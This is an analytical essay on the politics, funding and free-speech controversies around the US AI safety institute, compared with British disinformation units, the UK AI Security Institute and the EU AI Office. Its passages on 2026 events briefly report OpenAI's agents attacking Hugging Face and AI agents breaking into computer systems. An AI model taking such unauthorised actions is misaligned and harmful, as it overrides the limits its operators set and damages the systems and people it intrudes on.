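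In a story that ran on ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The claim rests on the word of two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. Some critics feared that officials would alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the institute prominence and money.

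Lutnick had complained about censorship, but by late 2026 critics had the opposite fear, that the White House would keep the government's own testers quiet to benefit the companies. The First Amendment offers little protection against that, because an administration generally may decide what its agencies publish. A law requiring the institute to publish its results would offer more protection.

An informal arrangement also makes pressure on developers harder to trace. If the White House wanted a model to answer a political question differently, it could pass the request through technical staff who already talk to the company, and no formal line of authority would show who had asked. There are no reports of this happening, but the possibility is a better reason to worry about free speech than anything in the critics' account of the institute under Biden, when its director reported through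 NIST.

### Support in Congress and from industry

The institute kept the support of influential Republicans. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the House science committee that writing the institute into law was an "important part of the larger AI agenda", according to MeriTalk. He wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had tried to do so in 2024, argued at the same hearing that it was unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency.

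On 25 June the committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the $10 million Congress provided for 2026, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill would also rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and then withdrew it. He seems to have done so because of a House rule that, Transformer reports, capped the amount at $20 million. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he also wanted more money for the institute.

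Two other votes that day are relevant to the censorship charge. The committee voted 29 to 0 to codify the NAIRR, a research computing scheme that Cruz's staff had described as a step towards monitoring speech. It also approved, without a recorded objection, a bill directing NIST to support research and standards for determining the origin of digital content, which is similar to the work on AI-generated content that Lutnick had dropped a year earlier. Roll Call describes disagreements about money, hiring and data centres, but none about speech. House Republicans on the committee evidently did not share Cruz's staff's view of these programmes, or did not consider it a reason to vote no.

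Kratsios returned to the committee in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources" because it had to compete with private companies for testers. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte called the attack proof that the institute's work was urgent and repeated that it would need about $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have voted for Obernolte's amendment.

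By August OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A company that felt coerced into censoring its products would be unlikely to ask for this, so the request is evidence against the charge of coercion. It is weaker evidence against the charge that the company cooperates willingly. OpenAI may also have made the request because it prefers one federal tester to a set of state regulators.

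Congress gave the institute only $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. Unlike the Board, the institute had a constituency that supported it, but it was doing more work on roughly the same budget.

### After the November midterms

Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the 3 November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the explanations that Khanna requested in August.

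No bill codifying the institute had become law by late November. H.R. 9363 and every other pending bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte still hoped to pass a broader AI bill, dating from the summer, before that deadline, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would establish the institute in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

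Obernolte's chances looked poor. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had jointly introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate developers of the most advanced models. After the election Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. They disagree about whether federal rules should override stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would preserve them, and that she had not yet published a new version of the bill. Trahan wants changes to the companies' obligations, so this dispute could delay the institute's legal basis although both parties support it.

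Congress had not agreed on overall spending totals for fiscal 2027, and the White House was submitting requests for another stopgap bill, according to a budget item published alongside Defense Daily's *Napoli Departs NNSA To Lead Louisiana Tech*. Stopgap bills usually continue the previous year's funding, which would give the institute about $10 million. On 8 November the institute still had no permanent director, and Raman was running it in addition to NIST.

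Trump had meanwhile given a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, the wider job of coordinating AI policy. He announced it on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the other leaders as a Pentagon technology official, the head of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" by platforms in 2025. According to Hindustan Times, the Force's charter gives it 120 days, or until early 2027, to write a report on subjects including AI risks, civil liberties and standards for advanced models.

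The Force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), which was also the Board's legal weakness. Trahan similarly criticized it for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. On 23 November Clayton also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office while the nominee waited for Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). An intelligence chief with three jobs will have limited time for a small testing office in the Commerce Department, although his Force will make recommendations on standards that affect it.

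Some bills waiting for the new Congress would change the relationship between officials and developers much more than codification would. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let DHS order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

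Both bills are about catastrophes, and the case for such powers is stronger after the attack on Hugging Face. But the bills would give the Commerce Department, which houses the institute, and DHS, which housed the Board and CISA, formal powers they could threaten to use against AI companies. A developer that received an official's complaint about a lawful answer from its model would have more reason to comply than Twitter had when CISA forwarded it a tweet.

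## AI institutes outside the US government

Cruz's staff warned that an AI institute could drift into policing speech, as they believe CISA did. Britain is a partial test of that warning, because one department there has housed both a unit that flagged citizens' posts to social media companies and an institute that tests AI models.

### Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit

The British government founded its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 to counter false information from foreign states, according to Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit*. In March 2020 ministers assigned it to counter false claims about the coronavirus. Like CISA's task force, it started with foreign influence and soon began reading what people in its own country wrote.

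In January 2023, the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth*, an investigation of the unit and several similar teams. According to the report, the group had sent scores of freedom of information requests, and dozens of public figures had used data protection law to ask what information officials held about them.

Some of the replies showed that officials had put Caroline Lucas, then a Green MP, in an "Election Disinformation Report" for calling the prime minister, Boris Johnson, a liar. They had also analysed critical comments by the Conservative MP David Davis, the columnist Peter Hitchens and Keir Starmer, who later became prime minister. The Law Gazette also named Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court justice. A separate team, the Rapid Response Unit, had monitored Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, after he complained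 that businesses were getting too little support.

Being named in an internal report may make people more careful about what they say, but it is not censorship. The evidence on flagging is more serious. Global Government Forum says that the unit flagged for removal posts in which senior politicians criticised government policy without getting any facts wrong. Big Brother Watch's campaign page *Ministry of Truth* adds that the government paid contractors over £1 million to search social media for posts that seemed to break the platforms' rules. Britain is a better example than CISA of censorship by cooperation, because its government paid people to look for posts, while CISA mostly forwarded what election officials sent it. But the campaign's summary of its findings doesn't show how often the companies agreed to remove a post, and that figure is missing for CISA too.

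The government replied in Parliament that the unit monitored "narratives" and trends, not individuals, although the posts it read might include people's names. Both sides could be right, because an official who searches for criticism of vaccine passports will find the MPs who criticise them, even if the official did not intend to monitor anyone.

### The new name and the 95% fall

In October 2023 the UK government renamed its Counter Disinformation Unit the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT). In a written answer reproduced in Powerbase's *Counter Disinformation Unit*, a minister said the new name reflected a revised remit covering foreign states, risks to elections, and AI and deepfakes.

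The team's internal policy, which Big Brother Watch obtained and published the next year, is broader than that. According to the group's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024), the policy hardly mentions national security and also covers "public safety". Staff must flag posts to platforms if they consider them harmful, think they break the platform's rules, or see an emerging threat in them. A post can meet any of these conditions without being illegal, foreign or false.

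The policy adds some safeguards. Staff may search for topics but may not repeatedly target a person, and ministers must agree to any sustained monitoring of a subject. Staff also may not flag posts by journalists, political parties or elected politicians, which prevents the cases that had caused the most embarrassment. Big Brother Watch asked why other members of the public don't get the same protection, and it is hard to think of a good answer.

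Big Brother Watch also says that flagging fell by 95% after it published its report. The fall is probably real, but the campaign didn't cause all of it. The earlier years included the pandemic, when the unit was busiest, so the number would have dropped anyway. The group also credits its work with closing the Rapid Response Unit, which shut in August 2022, five months before the report came out.

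The group took legal advice on challenging the policy and concluded that its chances were "low to none" unless it could find someone whose posts the team had flagged. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* had a similar problem. NSOIT's promise to keep less personal data makes such a person even harder to find, because people used those records to discover that they were in the reports. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee might have checked the team in private, but it complained in December 2022 that the government had refused to let it. Big Brother Watch said in September 2026 that the committee was still not allowed to do so.

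In August 2025 the Telegraph reported that the team had been monitoring criticism of "two-tier policing", the claim that British police treat some groups more leniently than others. Conservative politicians demanded an investigation. Foreign accounts may have helped spread the claim, but it was also a domestic political argument, and the team's new name was supposed to mean that it would stay out of those.

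### The AI Security Institute

When Rishi Sunak founded Britain's AI institute in November 2023, he said it would explore all the risks of AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. The institute and NSOIT both belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Britain separated the two jobs by giving them to different teams in the same department.

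At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would work on weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse images and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. At the conference that same day, the US vice president, JD Vance, accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free speech. Kyle did not present the change as a reply to American critics.

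Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new focus. He told UK Parliament that the new name better reflected what the staff had always worked on, and that his department dealt with bias and free speech elsewhere. By that account, the change mostly clarified who did what. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reports that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought he had given something up and called the change "disappointing".

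Kyle had said which subjects the UK institute's staff would leave alone, which Lutnick never did for the US institute. A developer can point to that commitment if an official from the institute raises a model's answers about immigration. But Kyle made it in a press release, a statement to Parliament and a letter to a committee chair, so a later minister could drop it as easily as Kyle dropped Sunak's interest in misinformation.

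### Experiments on political persuasion

The institute kept studying how chatbots change people's political opinions. Its website lists "Human Influence" as a research area, which covers how AI could be used to influence people's views and reduce their autonomy. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists the institute's main subjects as hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

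*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, is the UK AI Security Institute's largest published study of AI persuasion. It appeared in *Science* in December 2025, ten months after the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. The researchers recruited nearly 77,000 British adults and had each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position, and the researchers then compared participants' agreement with that position to a control group's.

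The models shifted people's opinions. Their persuasiveness depended more on their instructions and on how developers trained them after initial training than on their size or on tailoring arguments to the individual. Models that made many factual claims were the most persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

To measure the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, the researchers had to check the accuracy of hundreds of thousands of political claims. People feared the Board would make this kind of judgement, but the claims in the study came from a machine, and the participants had agreed to take part. The researchers also reported the trade-off, which anyone can dispute, rather than a list of opinions they disapproved of.

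As with the American tests, the risk to speech comes from what officials might ask developers to do with the results. A change that made a chatbot worse at arguing for lower taxes could take away something its users want, but there is no report of the institute asking for one. NSOIT was the British body that passed on people's posts, and Big Brother Watch doesn't list the institute among the units it objects to.

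### Money and staff

Press reports consistently describe the British institute as much better funded than the American one, but the size of the gap varies between reports. The New York Times compares £360 million of government backing, about $480 million, with roughly $10 million for the US institute. That is a ratio of 48 to 1, but the British figure has no stated period and the American one covers a single year.

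Annual figures give a fairer comparison. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year, about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, which is nearly nine times the American $10 million. Mint's *AI oversight* uses these figures and also mentions a £240 million grant in 2025, which would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year. Transformer's ratio of "almost six times" is also correct, but it uses the American total of about $15 million, which includes the federal loan.

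Transformer says that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart. The British institute reports having over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams.

The British institute's funding has given it influence with developers. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit the British testers with finding several weaknesses and the Americans with none. Like its American counterpart, the British institute has no regulatory power, so the companies accept its findings because they are useful. This suggests that an institute doesn't need leverage to be heard, although companies may also want to stay on good terms with a government.

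### The National Centre for Information Defence

On 22 September 2026 Burnham, by then prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would create a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation campaigns by hostile states. He gave few details. According to *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026), the Cabinet Office was leading the early work, and social media companies were among those helping to decide how the centre would operate.

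Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, called it a "Ministry of Truth". The next day, the American outlet Human Events, which hosts Jack Posobiec's podcast, used the same phrase in its headline. Posobiec had applied the phrase to the DHS Board in 2022.

*The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* (Jankowicz, 2026), by the Board's former director Nina Jankowicz, compares the two launches. She approves of the centre's name and its focus on foreign states, but she thinks Burnham repeated the Board's worst mistake by not saying what the centre would not do. She also faults him for choosing Russia's promotion of "far right narratives" as an example, since it suggested to people on the right that the centre was about them. Her advice is good, and the second point goes beyond presentation, because a centre that measures its success by how far such narratives spread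 will find it hard to leave their British supporters alone.

Big Brother Watch, which had exposed the earlier unit, was more measured than Farage. It accepted that the government should act against hostile states but asked it to limit the work strictly to overseas threats, accept oversight by the Intelligence and Security Committee, and explain what would happen to NSOIT. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, worried instead that the centre would not address domestic misinformation, according to Markovic (2026), in *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine*.

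The row did not spread to the AI Security Institute. A month later the government announced another £120 million for it (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Separate teams may have helped, but so did support from both main parties (a Conservative prime minister founded the institute and Labour ones kept it) and, by October, frequent news of AI agents breaking into computer systems. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes a different difficulty for the institute, which depends on companies' goodwill while calls for regulation grow.

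### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission has also put AI oversight and online platform regulation in one department, DG CONNECT, which handles technology policy. The Commission can impose fines in both areas. Its AI Office, created within DG CONNECT in early 2024, oversees developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act. Other DG CONNECT staff enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is responsible for both areas.

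The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to act on illegal content and reduce broader risks, including risks to elections. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Under the AI Act, it will be able to fine an AI model's developer up to 3%, a power due to start in August 2026.

Chatbots are already blurring the boundary between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). In January 2026 the European Commission opened a DSA investigation into X because its built-in chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. Staff who police platforms were now examining what a model would generate. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed letting the AI Office supervise AI systems built into the largest platforms, which would bring the office's work closer to DSA enforcement.

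The AI Office also has a code of practice that covers persuasion. Independent experts wrote the code, which was published in July 2025, and developers of general-purpose models can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess: weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and "harmful manipulation". The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

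This definition covers methods and scale, not which opinions are true, so it is narrower than the information integrity section in NIST's profile. But every election campaign engages in "persuasion". A developer that signs has to test for the risk and reduce it if it is too high, perhaps by training the model to argue less forcefully. Since developers usually sell much the same model everywhere, that change could affect American users too.

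*The Foreign Censorship Threat*, a staff report published in July 2025 by the House Judiciary Committee under Jim Jordan, argues that European demands under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) decide what Americans may post, because platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide. Its most striking example is an exercise at a European Commission workshop for platforms that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The Commission rejects the charge and correctly says that the DSA leaves other laws to define what is illegal. But a platform facing a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover has a reason to remove doubtful posts as well as illegal ones.

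The charge of coercion is therefore stronger against the DSA than against any American body in this history, but critics still need to show which lawful posts platforms removed because of it. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 isn't evidence of such removals, because it concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. US officials still called it an attack on free speech. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index from entering the United States. Her organisation was among those in the conservative outlets' complaint about the State Department.

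The best-known American attacks on the AI Office have been about regulation rather than censorship. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU urged the Commission not to adopt the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign it, citing legal uncertainty and rules that went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers manipulation, and objected to the rest, especially on copyright. Musk had accused the EU of censorship for years, so xAI's signature suggests that the company did not see that chapter as a threat to speech.

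That could change once the EU's AI Office starts fining developers. If it fined a company because its model was politically persuasive, critics of the Digital Services Act would immediately object.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in 2026. The institute is private, and Common Sense Media lists no governments among the institute's funders. The listed funders are foundations, wealthy individuals and three organizations connected to the industry: Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. CNN reported an annual budget of $20 million, more than the US government institute's.

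According to Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, the institute sets safety standards for young users, tests whether products meet them, and publishes the results for parents. The launch essay argues that government institutes concentrate on national security and neglect children.

Common Sense Media had already been rating AI products. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists ChatGPT-5 as "high risk", Grok as "unacceptable risk" and Anthropic's Claude as "moderate risk". Claude has the mildest rating of the three and Anthropic is a funder, which is a possible conflict of interest. But OpenAI's foundation is also a funder, and ChatGPT-5 was still rated "high risk". Common Sense Media says the institute alone is responsible for its standards and evaluations, and CNN reports funders have no say in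 the research.

The institute's judgements will be closer to content moderation than most of what government institutes do. Whether a chatbot is age-appropriate is a question of values, and parents will disagree about what it should tell a fourteen-year-old about sex or religion. A government office that issued such ratings would look uncomfortably like Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which listed publications it considered objectionable for readers under eighteen. A private institute that issues them is exercising its right to speak, and developers can ignore its ratings.

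The closest precedent for a censorship charge against the youth institute is the conservative outlets' complaint about NewsGuard, but that complaint relied on the State Department's support for the firm, and the institute lists no government supporter. A charge would be easier to make if governments adopted the institute's ratings. Tech Policy Press reports that the institute is already working with federal and state policymakers. A state could tell its schools to buy only well-rated products, because the state would be the customer. Banning the sale of badly rated chatbots to teenagers would be legally riskier. In 1970 federal courts blocked a Pennsylvania law and a Wisconsin city's ordinance that gave legal force to the film industry's own age ratings.

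## What the bodies shared, and what that predicts

DHS closed the Board in 2022, and CISA lost its disinformation work in 2025. Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, the US institute and the British institute all took new names between 2023 and 2025. The table compares these five bodies on nine features that critics or defenders have treated as important. Each cell is 1 if the feature made the body easier to attack or close, 0 if it didn't, and ½ if the evidence is mixed or missing.

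The scores describe the Board as of April 2022, the British unit as of early 2023 and the others as of January 2025, shortly before each body's fortunes changed. They also reflect past conduct, because critics kept objecting to switchboarding after CISA had stopped it.

| Feature | The Board | CISA's disinformation work | British unit | US institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
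| Legal basis | Secretary's charter (1) | Statute for the agency, silent on this work (½) | Government decision (1) | Department's decision (1) | Government decision (1) |
| Own budget line | None; borrowed staff (1) | None known; under $2 million (1) | Not known (½) | $10 million a year from Congress (0) | £66 million a year (0) |
| Name and launch | "Disinformation Governance"; no briefing for Congress (1) | Neutral agency name, "MDM" team inside it (½) | "Counter Disinformation"; quiet start (½) | "Safety"; orderly launch (0) | "Safety"; prime minister's launch (0) |
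| Leader with a record of political statements | Jankowicz (1) | Krebs, on the 2020 election (1) | None known (0) | None known (0) | None known (0) |
| Contact with companies about individual posts | Exchanges planned, no posts known (½) | Yes, until 2022 (1) | Yes (1) | No (0) | No (0) |
| Reliance on outside researchers | No (0) | Yes, to find and report posts (1) | Yes, paid contractors (1) | For advice on testing (½) | For research (½) |
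| Elastic harm terms | MDM (1) | MDM, "cognitive infrastructure" (1) | "Harmful" posts (1) | "Harmful or discriminatory outputs" (1) | "Social harms" (1) |
| Security task | None of its own (1) | Foreign influence, but domestic posts too (½) | Foreign states, but domestic posts too (½) | Weapons and hacking tests (0) | Weapons and hacking tests (0) |
| Support from industry and both parties | Neither (1) | Some Republican local officials (½) | Both main parties while in office (½) | Both (0) | Both (0) |
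| **Total out of 9** | **7½** | **7** | **6** | **2½** | **2½** |
| **Outcome** | Closed | Function removed, agency kept | Renamed and kept | Renamed and narrowed | Renamed, narrowed on paper, better funded |

### Ranking the bodies from the table

On these scores the Board was the most vulnerable, followed by CISA's disinformation work and the British unit, with the two AI institutes tied as the least vulnerable. This ranking is close to what happened, but anyone scoring the bodies in late 2026 already knows how each one fared, which may affect the scores. The nine features get equal weight only because there is no good reason to prefer other weights, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together.

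The table is more useful for ruling out explanations. Every body gets a full point for elastic harm terms, so vocabulary can't explain why some of them kept their work, although Cruz's staff and the Media Research Center built most of their case against AI bodies on vocabulary. Legal basis explains little more, since four of the five had no statute and the fifth lost its disinformation work anyway. The outcomes match more closely with whether a body had a security task and whether it had supporters.

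The prediction is furthest off for the British unit. With 6 points, it should at least have lost the job of flagging posts, but it kept that job under a new name, with some new limits. Its critics had far less evidence than the American critics did. Whistleblowers, a lawsuit and congressional subpoenas produced documents about American officials, while Big Brother Watch could not find a person whose post the British unit had flagged. Labour also had not promised to close the unit when it took office in 2024, and British politicians seem to dislike the unit mainly when they are in opposition.

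The prediction that the two institutes would fare equally was also wrong. The British one gained money, while the American one lost a task, two directors and much of its freedom to publish. The difference lies in what each country's incoming party had promised. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), pledged to repeal Biden's AI order because it "imposes radical left-wing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". In March 2025, NIST put "human flourishing" into its instructions to the American institute's partners. Labour made no comparable promise about the British institute.

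The Board and CISA's disinformation work have nearly equal scores, yet CISA continued that work for more than two years after the Board closed. Political scientists who study why agencies are abolished think it matters a great deal who holds power, but the table has no row for that.

### Why agencies end

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the federal organisations of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of the 1923 organisations, about 15%, had disappeared. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this method missed every agency created after 1923 and gone before 1973, and that it covered only the executive departments.

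Lewis therefore used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He prints this as 62%, but the division gives 59%, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. He then estimated what raised or lowered the hazard rate, meaning the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then:

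- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the founding president raised the risk by about 67%.
- The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress.
- A change from one party's full control to the other's raised the risk by 236%, and by over 260% in a new administration's first year.
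- Having a separate line in the budget made no clear difference.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data without the temporary agencies. Of the remaining 398, 227 had ended. Their theory is that politicians wait to close an agency until they have seen enough failures, because news about agencies is rare and usually bad, and closing one is costly and hard to undo. If that is right, the risk of closure should start low, rise to a peak and then fall. In the raw data it peaks at about five years, although their conclusion gives twelve.

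Their estimates also imply that agencies created by statute face about a third of the yearly risk faced by agencies created by the president's executive order, and that agencies created by a department's own order face about two-thirds. The Board and the US institute both came from departmental decisions.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied programmes rather than agencies. They found that Congress commonly restructures programmes, ends them or changes their funding, and argue that it is most likely to do so when its partisan make-up differs greatly from that of the Congress that enacted them. CISA's disinformation work was closer to a programme than an agency, but Congress had never enacted it and the executive ended it alone, so their explanation fits only loosely.

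Lewis's estimates, applied to January 2025, would put the US institute's yearly risk at about three and a half times CISA's. The institute had no statute and faced a president from the other party. Trump had signed the law that created CISA, so Lewis's method would treat him as a friendly president for that agency. Yet the institute kept most of its work, while CISA lost a third of its staff. Lewis classifies presidents by party, so his data can't capture one who turns against an agency he created.

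Carpenter and Lewis also counted something narrower than the harm at issue here. They don't treat a change of name as a termination, and they set aside agencies that still exist but that budget cuts have made ineffectual, arguing that such cases are rare and often lead to closure later. By their definition, the Board is the only one of the three American bodies that ended. Even the Board may have been too small to appear in the manual, and Lewis left out research institutions, which might exclude the institute.

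DHS closed the Board within four months, at an age when the risk of closure should be close to its lowest. That can still fit the theory that politicians wait because closing an agency is difficult, since the Board had borrowed staff and no clients and so was very easy to close. Kaufman wrote that agencies "expire because they make mistakes or become the victims of mistakes", and the Board did both within a week.

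Lewis and Carpenter describe the closure of two older bodies that resemble an AI institute more than the Board does, because both produced technical analysis. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until the new Republican majority closed it in 1995. The official reason was to save money, though many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. In the 1950s Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its functions to two other offices. The bureau's cotton price forecasts had annoyed members of Congress, and its community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives because it touched on race. Opponents disliked what the two bodies studied or found, though neither body had asked anyone to remove a statement.

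The US and British institutes turned three in November 2026, so on the raw data both are approaching the riskiest age. The American one should benefit from divided government after January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress under a Republican president. Carpenter and Lewis estimate that the risk of closure is over 60% higher under unified government than under divided government. In Britain, ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that had attracted press attention. Missing performance targets did not raise the risk. The British institute has survived one change of governing party, but its good reputation with developers may protect it less than its staff would hope.

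### Rival explanations

Trump's anger over the 2020 election may have been a bigger reason than the censorship charge for CISA's loss of work. He expressed that anger in the Krebs memorandum, and it would explain why CISA put regional security specialists on leave along with the disinformation staff. It helps to explain how hard the administration hit CISA, but not why disinformation work was a target across the government. In the same months the administration also closed the FBI's task force, wound down the State Department's office and stopped NSF's support for misinformation research, and none of these bodies had led the public rebuttal of his fraud claims.

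The closest thing to a grudge against the US institute concerns Anthropic. Collin Burns lost the director's job because he used to work there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. An institute that hires from AI companies can become a target for those companies' opponents, even if it never comments on anyone's speech.

Government-wide staff cuts explain most of the thousand or so departures from CISA, but not how the administration chose whom to remove first. Cutting a third of every team would have left two-thirds of the disinformation team in place, but DHS seems to have reassigned nearly all of it. Carpenter and Lewis found that budget pressure doesn't usually end agencies. Between 1946 and 1997, agencies were less likely to end when deficits were high, probably because closing one costs money at first. The effect is weaker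 when they account for the number of new agencies created each year, but it doesn't reverse.

As an explanation, deregulation fits the US institute best. The Republican platform criticized obstacles to innovation and left-wing ideas in the same sentence, and Lutnick complained about both regulation and censorship. Deregulation can't explain the other two American cases, since neither the Board nor CISA's disinformation team regulated companies. It also doesn't easily explain events in 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) describes an administration that began with a light touch and then became more active, as with the export controls on Anthropic. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the institute now has a role in the administration's framework for testing the most advanced systems before release. An administration mainly interested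 in lighter regulation would have cut that testing first, but this one kept it.

A Democratic administration closed the Board, so these bodies can close even when no hostile politician has taken office. By Lewis's measure, Biden was as friendly a president as the Board could have had. His appointee at CISA also ended switchboarding, and in Britain a Labour minister told the institute to leave free speech alone. Governments evidently withdraw voluntarily from work on contested speech when it does them more harm than good, though Mayorkas was also under Republican pressure.

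The two parties used their power differently. Mayorkas abolished the Disinformation Governance Board but continued DHS's work on disinformation, whereas Noem ended CISA's disinformation work without abolishing the agency.

### Content tasks go before security testing

The next three predictions come from the record above and could be wrong. All of them matter more if a government gives its AI institute content moderation duties, such as telling developers which lawful answers a chatbot should refuse. In the table, such duties would give the US institute a full point for contact with companies and probably half a point each for a blurred security task and weaker support. Its total would rise from 2½ to 4½, closer to the British flagging unit's total than to its own current one.

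A government that wants to shrink or reform an institute will usually cut its content tasks before its security tests. In 2025 Lutnick dropped the work on AI-generated content and kept the tests for weapons and hacking, and Peter Kyle made similar changes in London. Even the scoring of Chinese models for party propaganda, a task the Trump administration had created, seems to have been dropped, judging by Ro Khanna's complaint in August 2026.

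In May 2026 NIST reorganised the consortium that advises the institute. One of its original five working groups dealt with synthetic content, but none of the six new task groups listed in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* covers it by name. One new group covers chemical and biological security. Another, however, covers "bias and limitations of generative tools", so a subject close to content returned under an administration that had told NIST's partners to stop working on AI fairness.

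CISA is the strongest evidence against the prediction. The first staff it put on leave included security specialists, and within days the agency had paused all its election security work. Security work that shares a team, a budget or a subject with work on disputed speech can be halted at the same time. British persuasion research is a smaller exception, since it is about political opinions and has continued after the institute's change of name.

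The prediction would fail if a government cut an institute's weapons or hacking tests and kept its ratings of political answers. It could also fail through staff departures. CNA relays a report from October 2026, attributed to a White House official, that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. If the people who run the tests leave and the tests go with them, the institute may be left with little but guidance.

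An institute with content moderation duties is likely to lose those duties first and have its tests put at risk in the process. A separate team with its own funding would limit the damage, as separate teams may have done in Britain.

### A statute protects the agency but not the contested function

CISA is the clearest case. Its statute kept the agency open but did not protect the disinformation team or, for a time, the election security work.

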